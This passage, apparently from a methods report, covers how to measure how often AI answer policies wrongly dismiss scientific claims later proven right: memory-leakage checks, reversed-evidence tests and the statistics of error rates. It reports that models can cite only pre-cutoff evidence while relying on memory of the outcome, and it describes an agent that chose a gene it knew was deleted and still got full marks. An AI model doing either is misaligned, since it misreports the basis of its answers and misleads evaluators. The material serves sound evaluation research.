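Zhang and Stadie trained two downloadable Qwen models to rank stocks, predict athletes' salaries and predict court decisions. When the models were only told to observe a cutoff date, 2% to 13% of their evidence came from after it. Training reduced this to 0.6% to 3.7%. Zhang, Chen and Stadie's earlier claim-checking system, which needs no retraining, achieved a lower percentage than training did in five of the six combinations of model and task.

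These percentages cover only the evidence stated in a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues found that a model can write reasoning that cites no later evidence and still forecast suspiciously well. The reward for accuracy could even encourage this, because a model that remembers the outcome can earn the full reward by citing only old evidence while basing its conclusion on memory. Zhang and Stadie argue that the improvement is real because the retrained models did better than untrained ones on control questions about events after the models' training. But those were different questions from a later period, so the comparison can't rule out unstated use of memory on the original questions.

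Retraining also has practical problems. Each task needed between 894 and 1,200 training examples with known outcomes, and a tester will probably have fewer vindicated claims than that for the whole test. The tester also needs access to the model's internal parameters, which companies rarely give for their best models. The resulting error rate would be for the retrained model, but the public would still be using the original.

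### Why before-and-after comparisons don't measure leakage

A common way to check for memory leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They then compared the older half of the questions with the newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score, a difference that the usual check would wrongly count as leakage.

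This is likely because a model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. Someone who stopped reading the news in June will understand events in July better than events in December, without having read about either.

Scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones (lower is better). If it would have scored 0.10 on the older questions without memory of the answers, there is no leakage. If it would have scored 0.20, memory improved its score by 0.10. If the older questions were harder and it would have scored 0.30, memory improved its score by 0.20. The two observed scores are compatible with all three cases, and adding more questions would only measure those scores more precisely. For the same reason, equal scores before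 and after the cutoff don't prove that a model is free of leakage.

This objection seems to apply to Li and colleagues' 52% as well, since they also compared older questions with newer ones. Their second piece of evidence is a comparison of two models. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a better Brier score than GPT-5.1 (0.136 compared with 0.204). DeepSeek's training data runs to about the end of that quarter, while GPT-5.1's stops in September. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 compared with 0.23). This pattern makes leakage more likely, but DeepSeek's advantage could also come from having more ordinary background news from those months in its training data.

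### How a partial memory affects scores and labels

Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a faint memory can improve a probability score. They assume that memory pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the real outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is 0 if the model remembers nothing useful and 1 if it recalls the outcome completely. The forecast's distance from the outcome shrinks to (1 − *w*) of what it was. Because the Brier score squares this distance, the score shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of its honest value. The share of the honest score that disappears is therefore:

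1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*)

If *w* = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so a model that moves only halfway towards the outcome gets 75% of the benefit of remembering it perfectly. If *w* = 0.3, it gets 51%. In the barley example, a model that would give the fungus claim a probability of 40% without remembering the outcome gets a Brier score of 0.36. If memory moves that probability halfway to 100%, it rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of the original.

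The formula applies to probabilities, so a tester can't use it to correct a false-positive rate, which depends on labels. Suppose a model dismisses any claim to which it assigns a probability below 10%. If it would assign the fungus claim 4% without any memory of the outcome, it would wrongly dismiss the claim. A faint memory with *w* = 0.1 raises the probability to 13.6%, which removes the error. But if the probability without memory is 40%, the model wouldn't dismiss the claim, and even perfect recall leaves the false-positive rate unchanged. The effect of memory on that rate therefore depends on how many claims lie just below the threshold.

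### Two methods that can measure leakage

To measure leakage, the tester needs some information besides the scores. Zhang and Stadie describe two methods that supply it.

*Regression discontinuity* compares a model's accuracy on events just before and just after its training cutoff. The model's general knowledge should fade gradually from month to month, but it can't have memorized any outcome from after the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy at that date is a sign of leakage. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, not how much the model has memorized about events from decades earlier.

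*Difference-in-differences* uses a second, "clean" model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.06 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the clean model scores 0.05 better on the same older questions. The clean model's 0.05 can't come from memory of the outcomes, so the tester attributes only the remaining 0.01 to leakage. The clean model needn't be equally capable, but its knowledge must fade over time in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie tested a Qwen model using the old and weak GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model, they estimated leakage at 0.055. With the better-matched GPT-5, they found no significant leakage.

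Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on leakage they had planted themselves. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including invented news articles about forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. That copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the planted cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other, but the true improvement averaged only 0.024 per question. They explain that the planted articles also changed how the model answered unrelated questions, so they treat a jump as a sign of contamination and not as an exact correction.

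Among real models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear sign of leakage. Its advantage over archived forecasts from earlier GPT models jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models seemed to leak on the simple before-and-after comparison, but the second method found no significant leakage in them. Those models may still have leaked, because even with 1,646 questions, the tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

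Both methods also work with labels, because they accept any score with an upper limit. The tester can count a dismissal as 1 and any other answer as 0. Zhang and Stadie similarly scored models by the share of programming problems they solved at the first attempt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their own cutoffs.

Finding enough claims is difficult because regression discontinuity would need many that scientists settled within months of the model's cutoff. A tester would need roughly 300 vindicated claims on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point jump in a dismissal rate of about 25%. Scientists also seldom settle a claim on a single day. Most of the evidence for the ulcer claim appeared before the Canadian conference of 1997, so a model whose training ended in 1996 could already have predicted the verdict, and there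 would be little sudden change at the cutoff.

Difference-in-differences would need the same kinds of claims on both sides of the model's cutoff. It would also need a clean model, one not trained on the verdicts but capable enough to apply the policy. For disputes from the distant past, that model would have to be trained only on old text.

### Models that have read only old text

A model trained only on text from one period has no later knowledge to suppress, as Kocur (2026) points out in *Wieszcz-XIX*. Kocur trained small models on Polish texts from 1800 to 1918, and several groups have built larger ones in English.

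Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only answers made up of words from old passages and a short list of common function words. They also describe two related projects. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and talkie is a larger model with a cutoff of 1930.

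These models rarely give correct answers about events after their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues tested a version of TypewriterLM on 1,168 later events, and it dated and explained only 0.1% of them correctly. But it got only 6.2% of 576 earlier events right, so much of its failure on later events could be due to poor performance on events in general rather than to its cutoff. Talkie did better on earlier events, getting 34.5% of 719 right, and it got none of the later ones right.

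Some later information still gets into the training data. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library records that dated long-running publications by the year they began, so later volumes passed the filter. This error is especially relevant to tests on scientific claims because scientific journals often run for a century or more.

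The available cutoffs limit which disputes a tester can use. A tester could use Talkie for continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists accepted only in the 1960s. For recent disputes, Luo and colleagues mention models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A model with a 2019 cutoff would suit the dispute over whether COVID-19 is airborne. But neither Luo and colleagues nor Kocur lists a model with a cutoff between 1963 and 1999, so the ulcer pack of 1985 and the barley pack of 1998 have no matching model.

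A more basic problem is that these models may be too weak to follow a modern policy. Underwood and colleagues tested talkie and several current models on *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. When they measured how probable each model considered the authentic period answers, talkie did best among the open models they compared. When the models had to write their own answers, the version of talkie that can follow instructions did far worse than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

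| Task | talkie | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 6.3 | 93.0 |
| Writing a passage that fits the period | 32.9 | 71.4 |
| Knowledge and inference | 22.6 | 96.1 |

*Chronologic* tests historical writing and knowledge, not the ability to follow an answer policy. But a model that struggles to fill in a missing sentence is unlikely to be able to read four papers, work out which laboratories are independent and choose the right label. TypewriterLM can also process only 8,192 tokens at a time, or perhaps 6,000 words, so the three papers and review in the barley pack probably wouldn't fit. Testers would also need to translate the policy into period language, since the term "peer-reviewed" probably doesn't appear in the training text of a model with a 1913 cutoff.

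A tester could avoid the writing problem by giving the model a short summary of the evidence and measuring the probability it assigns to each label. This would use what talkie did best, but the tester would first have to check on practice claims that these probabilities are meaningful.

### Reversing the evidence

A tester can also check directly whether a model's labels depend on the pack by changing the evidence and running the model again. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applied this test to AI agents that analyse biological data. The researchers took 18 questions about measurements of single cells, such as which gene identifies a particular type of cell, and made edited copies of each dataset. In one copy they changed only irrelevant details, in another they removed the evidence for the answer, and in a third they reversed the evidence so that it favoured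 a different answer.

Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as *evidence-grounded* only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Only 41% of the answers met all three conditions.

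In one run, an agent had to name the gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark gave this answer full marks.

When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents had been relying on prior knowledge of particular genes. The same design can be used to test answer policies, but the percentages may not carry over, because these were data-analysis agents working on a small number of questions.

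For the barley test, the tester could make these versions of the 1998 pack:

| Version | Change | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Minority view with evidence |
| Irrelevant change | New file names and fictional author names | Minority view with evidence |
| Evidence removed | The three papers by the pathologists are missing | Unsupported |
| Evidence reversed | In all three papers, plants exposed to the fungus stay healthy | Unsupported |

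These labels follow the general definitions. If the policy under test is a specific rule, a person should apply that rule to every version before the tester runs the model. Under the publication rule, for example, the original pack is also "unsupported", so the tester can't use the fungus claim to find out whether a model following that rule uses the evidence. A claim with exactly two supporting groups would work, because reversing one group's results should change the label from "contested" to "unsupported".

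If a model still labels the fungus theory "a minority view with evidence" once the pack no longer includes the three papers, it must be relying on something other than the pack. If the label changes, the model is responding to the evidence, but memory may still influence it in less clear-cut cases.

The edits must be consistent. If the papers report healthy plants but the review still mentions the pathologists' positive results, a model that keeps its label may have based it on the review. Zhang and Li found during development that an agent had detected one of their changes from an old file name stored inside a compressed file, so the tester should also remove such hidden information.

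Hiding names may help too. The tester can replace the barley disease with "disease A" and the fungus with "organism B" throughout the pack, then ask the model which real dispute the pack describes. This is more likely to work for barley than for ulcers, since a doctor who swallows bacteria to test a hypothesis is easy to recognise. Hiding names also keeps the model from using legitimate background knowledge, such as what biologists knew about the fungus before 1998.

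The reversed packs can also show where the measured error rate is least reliable. Suppose a model dismisses 3 of 20 vindicated claims, or 15%. Its label follows the changed evidence for 12 of the claims, including all three that it dismissed. It doesn't dismiss the other eight, whatever the pack contains. The dismissal rate among the 12 is 25%, which suggests that 15% is too low. The true rate for all 20 may not be 25%, however, because the claims that a model remembers are probably more famous than the others.

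### Choosing a method

None of these methods removes memory leakage completely, so a tester will usually need several of them. A reasonable order is:

1. Ask the model how each dispute ended without giving it the pack. It should name the deciding evidence and an approximate date, because it could guess a bare "accepted" or "rejected". Report claims that it recalls separately from the rest. A failure to recall an outcome is only weak evidence that the model has no memory of it.

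2. If the policy is a precise written rule, have a person apply it to the same packs. The person's labels show how the rule performs without the model's memory. If the model dismisses far fewer vindicated claims than the rule requires, memory leakage is one possible explanation, and failure to follow the rule is another.

3. Look for claims that science settled after the model's training cutoff. The model can't remember those verdicts, so they give the cleanest result, although there may be very few of them. Labels that a tester registers now can add to their number later.

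4. For older claims, check whether there is a model trained only on text from before the time slice. Before using it, give it about 50 invented packs whose correct labels are obvious. If it gets fewer than 90% right (an arbitrary but reasonable minimum), its dismissals will say more about its weakness than about the policy.

5. If no such model is good enough, use the current model with the cutoff instruction and the two recall sentences. Run each claim with names shown and with names hidden, and include the versions of the pack with missing and reversed evidence. Because the prompt changes the policy, also run the model without it and report both results.

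6. Consider TEMPO only if the model's parameters are available and there are about 1,000 separate training examples. Use the reversed packs to check the retrained model as well, since its training penalises only the late evidence that it mentions.

7. Use regression discontinuity or difference-in-differences only with hundreds of suitable claims, and state the smallest effect that the test could have detected. With a few dozen claims, publish the measured rate together with the share of outcomes that the model recalled, and describe the rate on vindicated claims as probably too low.

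## Calculating the error rates and their uncertainty

Suppose a tester has run an answer policy, policy A, on 40 vindicated claims and 40 manufactured ones. (These counts are invented, and so are all the later results for policies A, B and C.) At the first time slice, policy A dismisses 10 of the vindicated claims and treats 4 of the manufactured ones as credible, which here means any label that isn't a dismissal, including "contested". The two error rates are simple fractions:

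false-positive rate on vindicated claims = 10/40 = 25%

missed-manipulation rate = 4/40 = 10%

Both rates would probably be different for another 40 claims from the same sampling frame, so the tester also has to estimate the uncertainty in each.

### How much 10 out of 40 shows

A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The *exact* method, also called Clopper–Pearson, excludes true rates that would make the observed count surprising. If policy A's true rate were 12.7%, a sample of 40 would contain 10 or more dismissals only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 41.2%, it would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 13% to 41%, so policy A may dismiss as few as one in eight vindicated claims or as many as two in five.

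Textbooks usually teach a simpler formula, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of claims:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For policy A, this method gives 12% to 38%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for AI evaluations with many questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many evaluations are too small for it. In that paper's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that with fewer than 50 cases and a rate close to 0% or 100%, the intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes as little as 60%. A historical test will usually have a few dozen claims, so the objection applies.

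Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. Anglin considers either acceptable. The Wilson interval for policy A is 14% to 40%, so the choice matters little here, but the tester should choose between them before seeing the results.

The textbook formula fails when a policy makes no errors. For 0 dismissals in 30 claims, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the policy certainly never errs. But a policy with a true error rate of 10% would still have a 4.2% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting all 30 claims right. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the upper limit at 3/*n*, or 10% for 30 claims. (The exact 95% interval reaches 11.6% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.) To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester would need about 300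 claims with no dismissals.

All these intervals account only for chance variation in which claims were sampled. Verification bias and memory leakage can shift the measured rate without widening the intervals.

### Five dates for each claim

Suppose each vindicated claim has five time slices, four years apart, with the last one two years before the verdict. The tester can then report the rate by years before the verdict:

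| Years before the verdict | Claims dismissed, out of 40 | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 25% | 13–41% |
| 14 | 8 | 20% | 9–36% |
| 10 | 6 | 15% | 6–30% |
| 6 | 3 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |

Counting years back from the verdict is more useful than using calendar years, because 1998 may be early in one dispute and late in another. But in real data, some disputes last longer than others. Only the long ones have a slice 18 years before the verdict, so the top row may differ from the bottom row partly because it contains different claims. The tester can check this by recalculating the table using only the claims that appear in every row.

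The *delay* is the time from the first slice until the policy stops dismissing a claim. Of the ten claims that policy A dismissed at the start, it had stopped dismissing two by the second slice, two more by the third, three more by the fourth and one more by the fifth. It was still dismissing the other two at the last slice, so the average delay can't be calculated. The median delay is between 8 and 12 years, because the policy stopped dismissing both the fifth and the sixth claim, in order of delay, within that period after the first slice.

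Slices four years apart can also miss short dismissals, such as the authority rule's 103-day error on airborne COVID-19. If a person applies the rule by hand, the tester can look up the documents that changed the label and calculate the delay in days. A delay measured up to the verdict also depends on an uncertain verdict date. Mao faced a similar problem with *lead time*, the number of years from when an AI generates a question to when researchers first ask it, and left it blank because nobody had established when researchers first asked each question.

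Pooling the five rows makes the interval too narrow, because labels for the same claim in different years are not independent. Policy A gave 29 dismissals in 200 labels, or 14.5%, and treating the 200 as independent gives an interval of 10% to 20%. However, a policy that dismisses the barley fungus claim in 1994 will probably dismiss it in 1998 too, because the evidence packs contain mostly the same papers. If a policy never changed its label for any claim, the four later slices would add no information but would still shrink the interval.

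Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*B* − 1)

*B* is the number of labels per claim. The *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between claims. It is 0 if labels of the same claim are no more alike than labels of different claims, and 1 if labels of the same claim always agree. For policy A, *ρ* is about 0.58, so the design effect is 1 + 0.58 × 4 ≈ 3.3. The 200 labels therefore contain about as much information as 200/3.3 ≈ 60 independent labels, for which a Wilson interval runs from 8% to 26%.

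### Resampling by claim

The *bootstrap* reaches a similar answer without a formula for the design effect. It imitates drawing new samples by drawing repeatedly from the sample the tester already has:

1. Draw 40 claims at random from the 40, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all five labels of every claim drawn.
3. Calculate the dismissal rate.
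4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

For policy A this gives a range of about 6% to 24%. The second step is the important one. Medical researchers who measure the same patients repeatedly have the same problem, and *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to software for such studies, warns against resampling single rows of data. A patient drawn twice also has to be treated as two separate patients. The guide recommends repeating every estimate within each round, which here would include any weights that correct for verification bias.

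The plain bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow in small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues and Anglin both found. Anglin suggests adding one imaginary member to the sample, with one success and one failure. In the historical test, this would be an imaginary claim with one dismissal and one other label. In simulations with about three texts per person, the condition closest to five slices per claim, roughly 95% of the resulting intervals contained the true value. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, only 91.7% did. Resampling people first and then each person's texts raised that to 94.7%, so a tester with dozens of slices per claim should use this two-stage version.

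Whole claims may not be independent either. Laveran's two claims about malaria had some of the same critics, and a policy that trusts those critics will probably dismiss both. In that case the tester should resample whole disputes instead of single claims. Miller gives the example of a reading test called DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error, and therefore the interval, three times as large.

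A language model may also label the same pack differently from one run to the next. Several runs are worth having, but the tester should average them into one score per claim and still count 40 claims. Each extra run helps less than the last. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, a second run removes a third of the variance and four runs in total remove half. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against steadying the results by lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how much its wording varies at random, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

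### Correcting for wrong verdicts

Some of the 40 "vindicated" claims may not have been vindicated. If a share *e* of the verdicts is wrong, and the policy dismisses a share *d* of the claims behind those wrong verdicts, then:

measured rate = (1 − *e*) × true rate + *e* × *d*

true rate = (measured rate − *e* × *d*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose 10% of the verdicts are wrong and policy A dismisses 80% of the claims with wrong verdicts. Its corrected dismissal rate is then (0.25 − 0.08)/0.9, or about 19%. In counts, 4 of the 40 claims don't belong in the group, and they account for about 3.2 of the 10 dismissals. That leaves 6.8 dismissals among 36 claims.

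The correction lowers the rate because policy A dismisses the misfiled claims more often than the others. If it dismissed 25% of them, the correction would change nothing. The tester can estimate *d* from the control group of genuine hypotheses that proved wrong. The corrected rate depends heavily on both numbers:

| Verdicts that are wrong | Policy dismisses 40% of those claims | Policy dismisses 80% of those claims |
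|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 22% |
| 10% | 23% | 19% |
| 20% | 21% | 11% |

To estimate *e*, the tester can ask fresh experts to re-examine a random sample of verdicts, but a small sample isn't enough. If they find 2 wrong verdicts among 20, the estimate is 10%, with an exact interval from 1% to 32%. With *d* at 80%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to 24%. A negative rate is impossible, so getting one would show that the assumed values don't fit the data. The correction also can't restore vindicated claims that the raters wrongly recorded as rejected, because those claims never entered the 40.

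Coders make mistakes too, and these need a different formula. Let *q*₁ be the share of real dismissals that the coder marks as dismissals, and *q*₀ the share of other answers that the coder marks correctly. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from epidemiology, is:

true dismissal rate = (measured rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for coding errors when a language model does the grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way as the verdict correction, by writing the measured rate as a mixture and solving for the true rate. If policy A's coder catches 90% of dismissals and codes 95% of other answers correctly, the measured dismissal rate of 25% becomes (0.25 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 23.5%. Applying the verdict correction afterwards gives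 17%, provided that the 80% dismissal rate for misfiled claims is already free of coding errors.

A corrected rate needs a new interval because *e*, *d*, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are all estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a bootstrap to calculate such an interval. It had used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, and had compared some of those decisions with known answers. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled 82 whole papers, drew new values for the model's two accuracy rates, and applied the correction again. The tester can do the same with claims instead of papers, also drawing a new *e* and *d* in each round.

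Applying the same correction to every policy can make equally strict policies appear to differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can happen when a judge's accuracy differs between the models it grades. Suppose policies A and B both dismiss 25% of claims, but A writes "debunked" and B dismisses by omission. A coder who catches 95% of A's dismissals and 75% of B's, with no false alarms, would report dismissal rates of 23.75% for A and 18.75% for B. Dividing both rates by the average catch rate of 85% gives about 28% and 22%, a false gap of six points. The tester should therefore measure the coder's accuracy separately for each policy.

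### Comparing two policies on the same claims

Suppose a more lenient policy B runs on the same 40 vindicated claims at the first time slice and dismisses 4 of them, or 10%. A test for two separate groups would compare 10 of 40 with 4 of 40 and give a *p-value* of about 0.08. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally likely to dismiss a claim. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05.

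That calculation ignores the fact that both policies judged the same claims. Here are the results claim by claim:

| | B dismisses | B does not dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| **A dismisses** | 3 | 7 |
| **A does not dismiss** | 1 | 29 |

McNemar's test uses only the eight claims on which the policies disagree. If neither policy were stricter overall, each would be equally likely to be the stricter one on any of the eight. The probability of a split of 7 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, would then be 18/256, or 0.070. This exact version of the test is too conservative, so it misses real differences unnecessarily. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios. The rate never exceeded 3.7%, although the test allows 5%.

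Fagerland and colleagues recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. For 7 to 1 that is 8/256, so the p-value becomes 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039. In the same scenarios, the false-positive rate of the *mid-p* test never exceeded 5% either. Their paper includes a real example with the same split, in which seven of 21 children developed over-reactive airways after a stem cell transplant and one lost the problem. The p-value for that result is above 0.05 without the subtraction and below 0.05 with it.

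The number of comparisons also matters. Someone who compares the policies at all five slices and reports only the best result has had five chances to find a difference by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison made. One of its methods, Holm's, multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, which would raise 0.039 to 0.195. Naming the first slice as the main comparison in advance avoids this adjustment.

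Even a p-value of 0.039 from 40 claims is weak support. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, suggests calculating how many cases a test would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size. This probability is called the test's *power*. For a gap of 15 points with this much disagreement between policies, the test would need about 62 claims, and the tester's 40 are about two thirds of that.

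Planning works the same way. If each policy runs on a separate group of claims, the number needed in each group for 80% power is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a 25% error rate from a 15% one requires 7.84 × 0.315/0.01, or about 250, claims in each group. Mao similarly calculated that confirming an apparent lead in the ten-question pilot would require about 209 questions per group. Two groups of 250 would need 500 vindicated claims, more than all 396 medical reversals in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' review.

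There is seldom a good reason to test two policies on different claims, because testing both on the same claims requires far fewer. If the policies' dismissals have a correlation of 0.5, about 126 claims are enough to detect the same ten-point gap. Kotawala found a similar reduction in 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, where the paired design needed fewer than half as many questions in the median case.

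### The share of dismissals that are wrong

A false-positive rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of all dismissals are mistakes. Suppose an AI system meets 1,000 doubtful claims, of which 30 are genuine minority hypotheses and 970 are manufactured. Assume that policy A's 25% applies to all genuine hypotheses, not only vindicated ones. It then dismisses 7.5 of the 30 (on average) and, with its 90% detection rate, 873 of the 970. The share of dismissals that are wrong is:

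7.5 / (7.5 + 873) = 0.9%

The company behind the system could truthfully announce that more than 99% of its dismissals are correct, even while the system dismisses one honest minority view in four. Anglin lists the technical names for these two measures. The first is *precision*, the share of positive results (here, dismissals) that are right. The second is the false-positive rate, which is one minus *specificity*, the share of negative cases that a method correctly leaves alone.

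Precision depends on the mix of claims, as the next table shows for the same policy:

| Genuine claims among 1,000 | Genuine claims dismissed | Manufactured claims dismissed | Share of dismissals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 | 873 | 0.9% |
| 300 | 75 | 630 | 11% |
| 500 | 125 | 450 | 22% |

The historical test can't supply this last column, because the tester chose how many claims of each kind to include. In the invented dataset, 10 of policy A's 46 dismissals are wrong (22%), but that figure depends on the dataset having equal numbers of vindicated and manufactured claims. To estimate the share for real questions, someone would have to take a random sample of the claims users ask about and establish the origin of each. The mix probably also differs by topic, with far more manufactured claims about diet pills than about barley.

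Policy A catches 90% of the manufactured claims, but it still treats 97 of them as credible, along with 22.5 genuine claims. Manufactured claims therefore make up 81% of the doubtful claims it treats as credible.

### Choosing between the two errors

The tester should always publish the two error rates side by side. Policy C in this table labels every claim "contested":

| Policy | False-positive rate on vindicated claims | Missed-manipulation rate |
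|---|---|---|
| A | 25% (13–41%) | 10% (3–24%) |
| B | 10% (3–24%) | 35% (21–52%) |
| C | 0% (0–9%) | 100% (91–100%) |

Between A and B, neither is better on both counts, and collecting more claims would only make the two pairs of numbers more precise.

The choice between A and B depends on the share of claims that are genuine, which could be measured, and on the relative harm of the two errors, which is a value judgement. Among 1,000 claims with 30 genuine ones, switching from A to B saves 4.5 genuine claims from dismissal and lets through 242.5 more manufactured ones. B is preferable only if wrongly dismissing one genuine claim does more harm than treating 54 manufactured claims as credible (242.5/4.5). If half the claims are genuine, the switch saves 75 and lets through 125, and the figure falls to 1.7.

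Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid it. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In his example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

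Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that settling on a probability is itself accepting a claim. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument. She still defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

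An answer policy is like such an adviser. It can give the barley fungus a probability of 3% and leave the farmer to decide what to do about it. But the written answer must either mention the fungus or leave it out, and the probability alone doesn't determine whether 3% is high enough to mention. Whoever sets that threshold has weighed the two errors, perhaps without noticing.

Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues that values can properly affect how much evidence we demand, because they bear on how harmful an error would be, but that they must not serve as evidence themselves. By this standard, a company may require stronger support before its AI system treats a claimed cancer cure as credible, since people could die if the claim is false. But it must not rate the evidence as weaker because it dislikes the people who promote the cure.

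People who worry most about false balance would choose policy A. A reader who learns that "some researchers disagree" may conclude that the field is evenly divided, and the tobacco companies' campaign depended on this kind of impression. The usual reply is that a good answer states the proportions, as in "almost all specialists accept this, and one group has reported data against it". This works for genuine hypotheses but less well for manufactured ones, because the answer would describe a fabricated study in the same words as a real one.

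The case for policy B is that dismissing a hypothesis can stop people from correcting a mistake. A doctor who asked about ulcers in 1985 and heard only about stomach acid would have had no reason to look for a bacterium. One doctor's prejudice affects that doctor's patients, but an AI system makes the same mistake for millions of users. Defenders of stricter policies answer that Marshall and Warren could still publish, and that specialists settle disputes by reading each other's papers, whatever a chatbot tells the public. That is a good answer unless researchers and funders use the same AI systems to decide what to read.

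A single threshold for every topic is hard to defend because the harms vary so much. Letting through a planted claim about hot dogs does almost no harm, while wrongly dismissing airborne transmission of COVID-19 in April 2020 could have exposed people to infection. Before seeing the results, a company should therefore write down, for each broad type of claim, how many missed manipulations it would accept to avoid one wrongful dismissal. Otherwise, it could choose numbers that favour its existing policy.

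## Using the result for claims made today

The invented policy A dismissed 25% of vindicated claims, with an interval from 13% to 41%. These figures describe old claims from one sampling frame and don't account for how a claim made in 2026 may differ from one made in 1985. A company that quotes the 25% for its current AI system is assuming that those differences don't matter.

### What has changed since the old disputes

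The most obvious difference between the tested claims and today's is the field, since the best sampling frames cover only medicine. If a policy treats health claims more harshly because the stakes are higher, a medical test will overstate its error rate in other fields. The test could understate the error rate in small fields, because a rule that demands data from two independent groups will dismiss a correct idea for longer where only three laboratories in the world study the subject.

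If the test covers several fields, the tester can adjust the overall rate to match the mix of fields that users ask about. Suppose a policy dismisses 35% of vindicated medical claims and 15% of vindicated claims in other fields, and 80% of the test claims are medical. The overall rate is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 15% = 31%. If only 40% of the minority hypotheses that users ask about are medical, the rate for those users is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 15% = 23%. The tester can't make this adjustment for a field that the test left out.

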